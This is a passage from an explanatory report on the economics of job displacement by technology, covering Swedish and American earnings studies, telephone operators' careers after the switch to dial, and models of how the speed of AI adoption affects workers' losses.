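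Edin and colleagues think even these figures may overstate the loss, because technology probably raised pay in the occupations they used for comparison. But former typists may have crowded into related jobs and held down pay there, which would make the loss look too small. When the researchers dropped the groups that mixed declining and healthy occupations, the estimate rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 per cent.

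Much of the difference from Pennsylvania arises because the Swedish average includes workers who never lost a job. If one worker in ten loses a job and then earns 25 per cent less, and the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 2.5 per cent. Over 70 per cent of the Swedes in the study, in growing and shrinking occupations alike, had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working by 2013. With so many people leaving anyway, employers could shrink an occupation mainly by hiring fewer newcomers. People who saw the decline coming could look for another job while still earning a wage. A mass layoff, by contrast, puts hundreds of people with the same skills into one local labour market in the same month.

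Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on helping people back to work may also have reduced the losses, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in American data, where their estimates were less precise. The decline they studied was gradual and mostly spared the most skilled occupations. They warn that faster change could cost workers more, particularly professionals who have paid a lot for skills that only one occupation uses.

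### Workers who lost jobs to technology

Two Goldman Sachs economists, Mei and Rindels, studied people who lost a job in an occupation that technology was shrinking, whereas the Swedish average covers a whole occupation and the Pennsylvania study covers layoffs from any cause. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that the two economists followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980.

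Over the ten years after losing a job in an occupation that technology was shrinking, workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people who lost jobs in other occupations. So about half of the long-run gap comes with losing any job, and the rest with losing one in a shrinking occupation.

Workers from these occupations took about a month longer to find a job, and their real pay when they started it had dropped by over 3 per cent more. Many moved into more routine work, where their remaining skills were less valuable. People who lost a job to technology between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, mainly because they bought homes later, and they were less likely to be married at any given age.

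A recession widened the gap between workers displaced from shrinking occupations and other displaced workers. Those from shrinking occupations spent about three more weeks unemployed, and their risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each rose by five percentage points.

The ten-point gap is much smaller than Pennsylvania's 25 per cent, probably because Jacobson and colleagues studied only people who had spent at least six years at one firm, in a state with a severe recession. Wallace adds in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that workers with shorter tenure also fared better in the Goldman study. That study doesn't show why any particular job ended. A typist whose employer went bankrupt would presumably count as displaced by technology, so the estimate describes what happened to people in affected occupations, and only indirectly the effect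 of the technology.

### Low earners and older workers

In Sweden, the people who had earned least within their occupation lost the most when it declined. The bottom third lost 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings over 28 years and more than a year of employment.

Edin and colleagues use the cost of switching jobs to explain why low earners lose most when their occupation shrinks. In the simplest economic theory, where switching costs nothing, the best typists should lose most when typing disappears, since few of them will be as good at anything else. A poor typist gives up little by becoming a cashier. But somebody who chose typing despite being bad at it probably had poor prospects elsewhere too, and will take longer to find an employer in a new line of work. Good typists also tend to leave before they are laid off, while weak ones stay until they lose the job. The records fit this account,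 since low earners from declining occupations spent an extra 63 days unemployed, a fifth more than the average.

The evidence on age is less consistent. Jacobson and colleagues concluded in the 1993 version of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* that losses depended only slightly on age and sex. But their sample included only people who kept earning, and older workers' largest losses come from stopping work. Swedes who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost four to eight months of employment when their occupation declined, and about half of that loss came from retiring slightly earlier. In the Goldman study, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost roughly half as much over ten years as other workers displaced by technology, because they changed occupation more readily. Savings and transferable skills also matter, and researchers combine such advantages into a measure of adaptive capacity.

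The kind of technology also affects who loses. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the wording of important patents with descriptions of job tasks, and linked the results to American workers' earnings from 1978 to 2016. Patents close to an occupation's routine tasks usually represented labour-saving machines. These machines cut the earnings of people already in the occupation by similar amounts, regardless of their age or how well they were paid for their line of work. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employer and took a large drop in earnings.

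Technologies whose patents were close to an occupation's non-routine tasks tended to make workers more productive, and total pay in those occupations rose. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned slightly less. The loss fell mainly on older and better-paid workers, who had been earning a premium for mastering the previous tools. A skill can therefore become stranded in an occupation that is still growing.

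Low earners in Sweden and high earners in the American data lost out for different reasons. A low earner whose job disappears may struggle to find another job, while a highly paid expert has a larger wage premium to lose when the method of work changes.

### When automation makes expertise worth more

Automating part of a job can raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on which tasks the machine takes over. Autor and Thompson divide each job's tasks into expert ones, which take specialised knowledge, and inexpert ones, which most workers could do. If a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and the newcomers push wages down.

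Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could handle, but their wages and employment changed in opposite ways after 1980. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 per cent, while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Scanners and stock systems took over the complicated tracking and pricing from inventory clerks and left them mostly counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13 per cent, while their numbers grew by 175 per cent.

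Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured a task's expertise by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation (a large shift compared with the usual differences between occupations), its wages rose by about 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. The same task can count as expert in one job and inexpert in another. Proofreading software, for example, could hurt an editorial assistant who earns a living partly by proofreading, but help a professor who finds it a chore.

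The two cases strand skills differently. An experienced inventory clerk could keep the job but lose the extra pay for knowing how to track stock. Expert accounting clerks gained, while those who had mostly done filing were probably among the third whose jobs disappeared. The 39 per cent rise doesn't mean that a typical clerk from 1980 ended up better off, because an occupation's average wage goes up when low-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology hurt individual workers significantly more than the change in their occupation's average pay would suggest.

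The kinds of tasks that machines take over can change over time. Amazon's stock systems made warehouse work simpler and easier to enter, but Autor and Thompson expect that the robots now replacing many of those jobs may leave a smaller number of more technical, better-paid jobs.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) builds this idea into a model in which AI can also simplify a task so that less skilled people can do it. In the paper's middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the gap between high and low earners narrows. The value of skill falls, verbal skill most of all, and relative pay falls most in many of the occupations that gain the most jobs. Current workers still gain on the whole, but results vary most among older workers, whose skills may or may not suit the new tasks. The average gain depends heavily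 on everyone taking up AI. It falls to 0.3 per cent when the model includes the cost of adoption, which is highest for less skilled workers.

### Keeping a job but losing its prospects

A machine operator who keeps the same job at the same pay can still lose a lot of future income if the usual promotion disappears. Suppose the operator earns $60,000 and would have become a supervisor on $75,000 after five years. If robots eliminate the supervisor's job, the operator loses $15,000 a year from the sixth year to the end of a 20-year career, with a present value of about $137,000. That is not far short of the loss from the 20 per cent pay cut, but surveys of displaced workers would not record it.

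*Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of loss in the United States using "career value". This is the present value of the lifetime earnings a worker in a given occupation and place can expect, including the chances of moving to better or worse jobs. The paper estimates it by combining local wages with the moves between occupations recorded in more than 18 million job-board résumés dated 2000 to 2017.

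Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages raised the average career value by about $16,100, but worse chances of moving up lowered it by $12,500. In 2004, production workers often went on to jobs in management or engineering. By 2016 fewer did, and more of those who left production ended up in jobs that paid the same or less.

Petrova and colleagues estimated how much robots contributed by comparing areas whose industries use many robots with areas whose industries use few. Local conditions might affect both robot purchases and careers, so the researchers predicted American adoption from adoption in Europe, where American labour markets have little influence. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 per cent, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and the rest from poorer chances of moving up. The measure of robot use is approximate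 because it assumes that a factory in one area uses about as many robots as others in its industry.

A college degree gave little protection. People with six to 20 years of experience lost the most. They had probably invested heavily in one career and were less free than beginners to start another. Workers with over 20 years lost less, although much of the other evidence shows that older workers fare worse. One likely reason is that they had already received most of their promotions, so they had fewer left to lose to robots.

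## What happened to telephone operators and the women who came after them

Robots and software usually spread through an occupation over many years, so it is hard to say when a worker's skill lost its value. Telephone operators are an exception, because local newspapers announced the day each city's telephones would change to dial. From that day, the city needed only a fraction of its operators.

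### The work at the switchboard

The switchboard had a socket for each subscriber's line, and one exchange served up to about 10,000 subscribers. In a large city, one operator took the caller's request and a second rang the other party. At busy times the first might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), a companion to their study of operators' careers. The first operator also timed each call and wrote the billing ticket.

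Telephone companies wanted young women with good hearing, legible handwriting and patience with irritable customers. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work, but it was tiring, and up to 40 per cent of operators left every year. In 1920 operators made up about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. Because of the turnover, a larger share held the job at some point, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it was nearly 14 per cent of those born around 1900.

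Operators spent little money learning the work, since they were paid as trainees. Senior operators had more to lose, because few other jobs open to women at the time offered a career.

### How a city changed to dial

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, reportedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and sent Strowger's calls there. He offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, and got no reply. According to the Richmond Fed's history of telephone operating, Bell's managers thought that human operators gave better service and that dialling pushed work onto the customer.

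The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) explained how the switch worked in a small exchange, where a hundred lines ended in a bank of contacts with ten rows of ten. To call 63, the caller dialed 6, which lifted a moving arm to the sixth row, and then 3, which turned the arm to the third contact in that row. If the line was free, the telephone rang without an operator making the connection.

AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic switching equipment for large cities in 1917, and the first of its companies installed it in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. A company typically spent two or three years preparing an exchange by installing the machinery, handing out new telephones and printing new directories. The cutover took a few minutes, as workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

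The Bureau estimated that dial removed about two-thirds of the operator jobs in an exchange. One exchange it studied had 244 experienced operators and 35 trainees in 1926, the year before it changed over to dial. A year later it had 186 experienced operators and one trainee. By 1930 it had 120 and four, although it was handling 12 per cent more local calls.

Companies could not shrink their workforce gradually, even though they knew the date of the switch to dial years ahead, because the old switchboard needed a full staff until the last day. The Bureau found that exchanges had to employ more operators than usual while they prepared. Without this constraint, attrition could in principle have achieved almost all of the reduction. If 40 per cent of operators leave each year and the company replaces none of them, 36 out of 100 remain after two years, close to the third of the staff that a dial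 exchange needs.

### A comparison between cities

Similar cities often switched to dial many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross read more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date these changes. Most of their analysis covers the 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because smaller cities usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover to dial by 1940.

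The comparison would be misleading if companies had installed dial service where young women already had plenty of other jobs, since those jobs would hide the harm from losing operator jobs. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment had not been rising unusually fast before cutovers, and their results held when they allowed for expected local job growth. City size explained the timing of cutovers far better than anything else they measured.

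Labour disputes may have had a small influence on the adoption of dial. Mass Moments' *April 20, 1919*, a page on a Massachusetts history site, attributes the arrival of dial to a strike that stopped New England's telephones and won operators a raise. In the national data, cities with unionised operators were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial by 1940, but population had nearly ten times the explanatory power.

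The two economists used family-tree records to trace more than 27,000 operators, about one in six, to the next census. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women whom the trees tend to miss. Operators in dial cities were no easier or harder to trace than others, so the untraced operators probably don't distort the comparison much.

### What the operators were doing ten years later

When a city changed over to mechanical switching, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and stayed down. This eliminated nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by young women in the city.

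Ten years after the earlier census, women who had been operators in a dial city were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators than women who had started in the same job in cities without dial. Dial removed most of the jobs, but the gap was this small because most operators left within ten years anyway. In cities without dial, only about a quarter still had the job after ten years, so a third of those who would have stayed lost the job because of dial.

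The table gives the effects by age at the start. Each range covers two comparisons, one within each city and one between each operator and similar women in her neighbourhood.

| Effect of dial ten years on | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone-company operator | −5 points | −7 to −8 points | −12 to −14 points |
| Working at all | −3 to −4 points | about −3 points | about −7 points |
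| In a lower-paying occupation, among those working | +6 to +7 points | +13 to +19 points | +6 to +9 points |
| Usual pay in the woman's occupation, among those working | −6% | −6% | −3 to −4% |

Operators over 25 were the most likely to leave work altogether. More than half of those who lost their jobs to dial service had no paid work at the later census. The figures for younger women's employment are less certain, and most could be due to chance.

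Among all the former operators who were still working, those from dial cities were 11 percentage points more likely to have changed career and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In cities without dial, former operators ended up in occupations that paid about 8 per cent more than those of similar women who had started in other jobs. In dial cities the advantage was only about 2 per cent. Dial therefore cost them 5 to 6 per cent relative to what they could have expected, but this doesn't mean that their pay fell.

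The pay loss looks smallest among the oldest women, but that may be misleading because many of those with the worst prospects had probably stopped working and so had no occupation to compare.

Even for women who kept working, the figure probably understates the loss. The census didn't record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned every woman the 1940 median pay of women in her occupation. An operator with ten years' experience who became a novice typist would count as earning a typical typist's wage. The measure therefore misses most of what she lost by starting again at the bottom, which is a large part of the loss when a skill is stranded.

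Few operators kept using their skill. Hotels, hospitals and large firms had their own switchboards, and the number of operators working outside the telephone industry grew from about 2,400 in 1910 to 41,000 in 1940. Yet women displaced by dial were hardly more likely than others to get one of these jobs, and only about one percentage point more likely to find a different job in a telephone company. Some moved away, especially those over 20, although few people at the time expected a woman to move for her career.

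### Seventy-eight women and the help they got

In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor published a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices, seven on private switchboards and four in factories. The remaining 27, more than a third, were in neither group. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed first and now earned less than before.

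The survey is small, and because it took place during the Depression, it can't separate the effect of dial service from that of the slump. But it describes the first year, which the census misses because it was taken only every ten years.

The Women's Bureau reported that telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the operators. This is the only organised help that Feigenbaum and Gross describe. The United States had no national system of unemployment insurance until after 1935, so an operator who lost her job in the 1920s had to rely on savings, family or a new job.

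Operators had also lost much of their power to bargain for help. Company-controlled unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s, a few years after the successful New England strike. Newspapers kept reporting the job losses, and in 1940 Congress held hearings at which union representatives faced AT&T executives, but by then 60 per cent of Bell telephones were already on dial.

### The women who came after

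Young women who reached working age after their city switched to dial did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross compared women of the same age in successive censuses, before and after the switch, and found no detectable drop in the share with jobs and no change in the shares who were married or still at school.

Dial removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 per cent of all young women in a city, including those not working. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that employment among young women rose by 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.43. Employment could therefore have fallen somewhat, and they can only just rule out, at roughly the 10 per cent level, a fall as large as the number of operator jobs removed.

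The kinds of jobs that young women took give more detail. The next table follows the share of working women in each occupation.

| Change after dial | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Restaurant workers | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Usual pay in their occupations | −2% | no clear change |

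Women in their early twenties moved largely into office jobs that paid about as well as the switchboard. Teenagers more often became waitresses and earned a little less, so the entrants did bear some of the cost. But it was a much smaller loss than that of an older operator who never worked again. (AI has so far shown the opposite pattern, with the damage falling mainly on entrants.)

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference mainly to the years older operators had already spent in the work. Entrants were also the kind of worker employers wanted for beginners' jobs. By 1940, more than 70 per cent of the remaining telephone-company operators were over 25, compared with about 30 per cent in 1920, so the companies had cut entry-level hiring more than senior jobs. Women who would once have become operators applied for other jobs instead.

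### Where the new jobs came from

Feigenbaum and Gross considered six explanations for what created enough work for the young women the exchanges no longer hired. They thought the last was the most likely.

The two economists compared wages across cities in 1940 and found no sign that employers had taken on the extra women because wages had fallen. The test is weak, though. It could not rule out wage changes of 10 per cent in either direction, and an extra 1.5 per cent of young working women looking for other jobs would hardly have changed wages that much. The women do not seem to have taken jobs from other groups either, because young white women's share of secretarial and restaurant jobs did not rise.

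Dial did not bring young women other telephone jobs, since the mechanics were nearly all men and young women's employment in other telephone work, such as clerical jobs, did not change. Nor did it help other businesses grow by making calls cheaper, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dial to pay for the equipment. Dial saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The number of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not jump when a city got dial, so the spread of electricity and cars probably did not create jobs at the same moment.

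The remaining possibility is that employers found new uses for the women. A doctor who could never compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial jobs after cutovers came in local industries that had never employed a secretary. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that advertisements for these occupations increased.

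This is good evidence for office work. It is weaker for restaurants, where the youngest women went, because the researchers found no similar spread into new industries there. Restaurants may simply have expanded or paid a little less. The argument also depends on ruling out other explanations, and the wage test ruled out very little.

Young women's employment did not recover everywhere. It fell after the cutover in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, and in places where the first years of the Depression were worst. The more severe the slump, the larger the fall. Employers find new uses for spare workers when they have customers to serve, and many lacked customers in 1932.

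### Why it took sixty years

Dial service had reached 32 per cent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last Bell exchange, on Santa Catalina Island, California, did not convert until June 1978. The Depression slowed the conversion and wartime limits on copper nearly stopped it, but neither lasted long enough to explain a delay of almost six decades.

In their companion paper, Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons. Operators' work was tied to almost everything else a telephone company did. They timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and worked with a numbering system designed for speech. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a number, but a dial with only digits couldn't send a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to design equipment to connect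 its manual and automatic exchanges.

Their model shows why this discourages gradual change. Suppose automatic switching on its own would save 2 cents a call but add 3 cents in costs from mismatched billing and equipment. The company would be better off keeping its operators. Changing everything together avoids the mismatch and saves more, but the investment is so large that it pays off only in a big market.

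The second reason is that the saving grows much faster than the market. An exchange with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to the number of possible connections, the larger exchange saves a hundred times as much by automating, with only ten times as many customers. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the data had dial service in at least some areas, compared with 7 per cent of cities outside the largest 500. Better equipment gradually made smaller exchanges worth converting.

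Britain and Australia took just as long. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991. The state owned the telephone service in both countries, so AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly probably wasn't the main cause of its delay.

Dial spread so slowly that the number of operators nationwide rose before it fell. Feigenbaum and Gross count about 135,000 in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number then recovered, and AT&T's operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, according to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an online history of the job. The growth of the 1920s did little for an operator in Lawrence in 1924 unless she could move to a city that still needed operators. The slow spread probably did more for women entering the workforce, because those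 whom the exchanges no longer hired were looking for other work in only a few cities at a time.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

Women in the 1920s had few other jobs to choose from because many employers reserved jobs for men and some refused to hire married women. Without these barriers, a 35-year-old operator might have found another job more easily. But operators were white and had more choice than Black women. Feigenbaum and Gross note that these barriers could have made the losses either larger or smaller than they would be today.

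The shock was also small compared with the whole economy, since a city could lose most of its operators and still have nearly all its other jobs. Operators made up about 2 per cent of women's employment, similar to the share of American workers who were cashiers in 2017.

The jobs that the next generation of women took were growing regardless of the switch to dial telephones. About 20 per cent of American working women outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did by 1950. Dial telephones automated switchboard work, but people still did the typing, filing and note-taking. If machines had also automated those tasks, they would have eliminated the jobs that most of the better-paid entrants took.

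## Why a fast transition costs more than a slow one

An occupation can shrink without layoffs as long as it shrinks no faster than people leave it. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and 10 per cent of them retire or move on each year. Halving the occupation over ten years at a steady rate means cutting it by 6.7 per cent a year. More people than that leave anyway, so employers lay nobody off and hire about 25,000 newcomers over the decade. Halving it over three years means cutting it by 20.6 per cent a year. Attrition then accounts for about 24,000 of the 50,000 lost jobs, and layoffs for the other 26,000.

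When an occupation shrinks faster than people leave, the share of lost jobs that ends in layoffs is:

**1 − (yearly attrition rate / yearly rate of shrinkage)**

With attrition of 10 per cent a year, employers have to lay people off if they halve the occupation in less than about six and a half years. The occupation ends up with 50,000 people whether the transition takes three years or ten. But if each laid-off worker loses $163,000, like the worker in the earlier example who earned 20 per cent less for 20 years, the three-year transition costs workers about $4.2 billion more than the ten-year one.

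Attrition of 10 per cent a year is a high estimate for many occupations. Over 70 per cent of the Swedes whom Edin and colleagues followed had left their occupation after 28 years, or only about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, even the halving over ten years would require around 20,000 layoffs. People also tend to stay in their jobs when other jobs are scarce, so attrition may slow just when employers are relying on it. Employers can raise attrition by paying people to leave, as they did on the docks.

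### A queue to get back to work

Laid-off workers also compete with each other for training places, instructors, job counsellors and vacancies, which are limited and take time to expand. Levy Yeyati models this by comparing two futures in which AI eventually does the same amount of work but arrives at different speeds.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It grows each year by κ × *a* × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far and κ sets the pace. Growth is slow at first because few firms have the technology, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when few firms are left to adopt it. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in the slow future and 4.4 years in the fast one.

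Levy Yeyati assumes that AI ends up doing 35 per cent of all work and that firms have adopted a tenth of this at the start. The slow and fast transitions therefore both displace 31.5 per cent of the workforce in total. At its peak, the slow one displaces about 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year and the fast one about 8.8 per cent.

Displaced workers then have to retrain and find a job. The number who manage it each year is:

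**M = Z(1 − e^(−rU/Z))**

*M* is the number of displaced workers who return to work in a year, and *U* is the number still trying. *Z* is the most workers the system can handle in a year, and *r* is the rate at which people would get through if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati uses records from a US federal training programme to set *r* at 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person.

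When *U* is small, *M* is almost exactly *r* × *U*, so everybody moves at full speed. As *U* grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and *M* approaches the ceiling *Z*. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical workforce of 100 million, using Levy Yeyati's main value for the ceiling, 2.625 per cent of the workforce a year.

| Displaced workers still trying | Back in work per year | Average wait at that pace |
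|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 123,000 | 10 months |
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 12 months |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 25 months |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 46 months |

When the queue grows from 5 to 10 million people, the number who successfully return to work barely rises, so the main effect is a longer wait for everyone.

In the model, displaced workers choose between staying in the queue and leaving the labour force for good, perhaps on disability benefits or an early pension, and some leave. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because workers wait longer for a new job. The job also pays less, since many retrained workers enter the same occupations at once.

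On the slow path, 8.0 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26.0 per cent on the fast path. In the hypothetical workforce of 100 million, that is 2.5 million people against 8.2 million. Only the fast-path figure is a finding, because Levy Yeyati set the model up to produce 8 per cent on the slow path, to match a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans in which the figure ranged from 4 per cent of those under 35 to 18 per cent of those over 54. Levy Yeyati based how strongly people react to a longer wait on research on unemployment benefits, in which ten more weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3 per cent. Levy Yeyati also had to assume what share of these departures were permanent, and chose a quarter.

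### Whether the speed pays for itself

Fast adoption also brings the gains from AI about six years earlier on average. Levy Yeyati calculates that, counting output alone, AI has to raise labour productivity by 12.0 per cent between the start and full adoption for these earlier gains to outweigh the additional waiting and departures. About two-thirds of this threshold comes from people leaving work for good, and the rest from time spent in the queue. The threshold drops to 7.2 per cent if the calculation also counts the value of free time to people outside work, which the model sets at 58 per cent of the pay they give up.

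For comparison, Levy Yeyati uses two OECD scenarios from 2024, in which AI raises productivity by 4.1 or 9.4 per cent over ten years. The higher gain is enough to justify the fast path at the 7.2 per cent threshold but not at the 12.0 per cent threshold, and the lower gain falls short of both. If AI is more capable than the OECD assumed, it will raise productivity more but probably displace more people too. With 45 per cent of work automated instead of 35, the 7.2 per cent threshold rises to 9.9 per cent. Scaling up the OECD gains in proportion gives 5.2 and 12.0 per cent, so the higher gain still exceeds the threshold and the lower one still does not.

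An employer that displaces a worker doesn't pay for the losses this causes other people in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more displacement at the peak of the slow path costs those people a combined 1.29 years of average earnings, on top of the 1.22 years lost in the displaced worker's own transition. Five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years, partly because of discounting. If average earnings are $60,000, waiting five years would save other workers about $50,000. A firm that gains $30,000 by replacing somebody now instead of in five years will go ahead, even if it has to compensate that worker in full, and society will be worse off.

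### What the queue model assumes

Nobody has measured the ceiling *Z*, so Levy Yeyati reports results for a range of values. Doubling it lowers the threshold from 7.2 per cent to 3.4 per cent, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.0 per cent. If the ceiling falls much further, the threshold drops back to 7.6 per cent, because so many workers already give up in a slow transition that a fast one discourages fewer additional workers.

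At the ceiling's main value, more than four million Americans a year could return to work. The federal programme used to set the model's retraining speed trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the ceiling covers every route back to work and most people who lose a job find another without formal training. Even so, a government currently runs little of the capacity in the model. The exact shape of the formula matters less, since a different curve with the same ceiling gives a threshold of 7.4 per cent.

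The value of free time has a larger effect. The 58 per cent figure comes from an experiment with job applicants, who may value time off differently from a 58-year-old who has stopped looking for work. If free time is valued at 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 9.5 per cent, and at 72 per cent it falls to 6.1 per cent.

The model's biggest omission is still the occupation-specific skill that workers lose when they are displaced. A slow transition gives them more time to use that skill. The worker in the earlier example, who was displaced after five years with $20,000 of training costs stranded, would have recovered everything in eight years, before interest. A slow transition also lets young people who see the decline coming avoid paying for the training. So the model probably understates how much a fast transition costs these workers.

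### Workers who cannot borrow

Timing also matters because banks rarely lend against future wages. Displaced workers' pay usually drops and then partly recovers, and a worker who expects this would like to borrow during the bad years and repay later.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too quickly because they give too little weight to workers' losses in the first few years. Suppose a displaced worker can spend only $40,000 a year while changing occupation and $55,000 a year afterwards. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's spending, a dollar during the change is worth 55/40, or nearly 1.4 times, as much to the worker as a dollar afterwards. A firm deciding when to automate compares this year's money with next year's at the ordinary interest rate, perhaps 2 per cent, which is far too low to reflect that difference.

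Their full model simulates the American economy from 1980, when over half of employment was in routine jobs. Workers who switch occupation lose 18 per cent of their productivity. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level, while in the best case for society it takes 22. The government can slow automation to this pace with a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to around 7 per cent over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25.

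The overall gain is modest, equivalent to 0.20 per cent more consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 per cent, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. An earlier draft by Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4 per cent, so its size seems to depend heavily on the details of the model. In the published version, the gain is larger when the pay gap between automated and other jobs opens faster than it did after 1980, as people fear it will with AI.

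The argument also holds only if the government has no better way to get money to displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a wage supplement worth about $20,000 to the average affected worker would help as much as the tax. They doubt that governments would pay it, because the total would far exceed what the United States budgets for its existing program for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade.

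### Waiting for the next generation

Some people never move to a new occupation, however long they have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men moved into the jobs that two waves of technology favoured. Electricity and assembly lines raised demand for manufacturing trades after 1900, and computers raised demand for workers such as scientists and managers after 1980.

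Employment in the manufacturing trades grew quickly, and older and younger men moved into them to a similar extent. In the computer era, pay in the favoured occupations rose fast between 1980 and 2000, but employment in them grew only slowly after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers. This is probably because manufacturing work around 1900 resembled what other men were already doing, whereas computer-era jobs were less like the work most people knew. Adão and colleagues found more generally that new technology raises an occupation's pay more and its employment less when the occupation's tasks are unlike those elsewhere in the economy.

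A transition that has to wait for new cohorts can't go much faster than people retire. With 40-year careers, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year. Retirement would therefore account for 37 per cent of an occupation over Levy Yeyati's slow path and 11 per cent over the fast one. The remaining workers have to move to jobs they may not be able to do, or stop working.

It is not clear which of the two earlier waves AI resembles. If AI makes unfamiliar tasks easier to learn, older workers may change occupations as they did after 1900. If the new jobs require skills that take years to acquire, the computer era is the better comparison.

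Slow adjustment by workers causes its own losses, because the gains from a technology take longer to arrive when few people can work with it. In Adão and colleagues' model, letting incumbent workers move more easily removes about a third of the loss from a slow transition. A slow response by workers therefore hurts everybody, though some people may benefit if the technology itself arrives slowly.

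### Firms that ignore lost demand

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason why firms might automate too much. Laid-off workers are also customers. When a firm replaces its staff, it keeps the whole saving, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose ten firms sell in the same market, and AI can do a $60,000 job for $18,000, saving $42,000. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the rest in this market, so the ten firms' combined sales fall by $21,000. The firm that made the layoff loses only a tenth of this, or $2,100. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, and each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI to the next job reaches $39,900, which is the saving minus its own lost sales. The ten firms together would do best to stop at $21,000,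 which is the saving minus all the lost sales. In the model they automate almost twice as many jobs as would be best for them, and both owners and workers end up worse off.

Firms that foresee the problem still have reason to automate, because a firm that holds back loses sales when other firms lay off workers and also gives up its own savings. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each firm gains by breaking it. A universal basic income would protect people's living standards but not change the firm's calculation, because everyone gets the payment whether or not a job is automated. A tax on profits would not change it either, because it shrinks the gains and costs of automating in the same proportion. Retraining and giving workers shares would narrow the gap. Only a tax on each automated job, $18,900 in this example, would close it.

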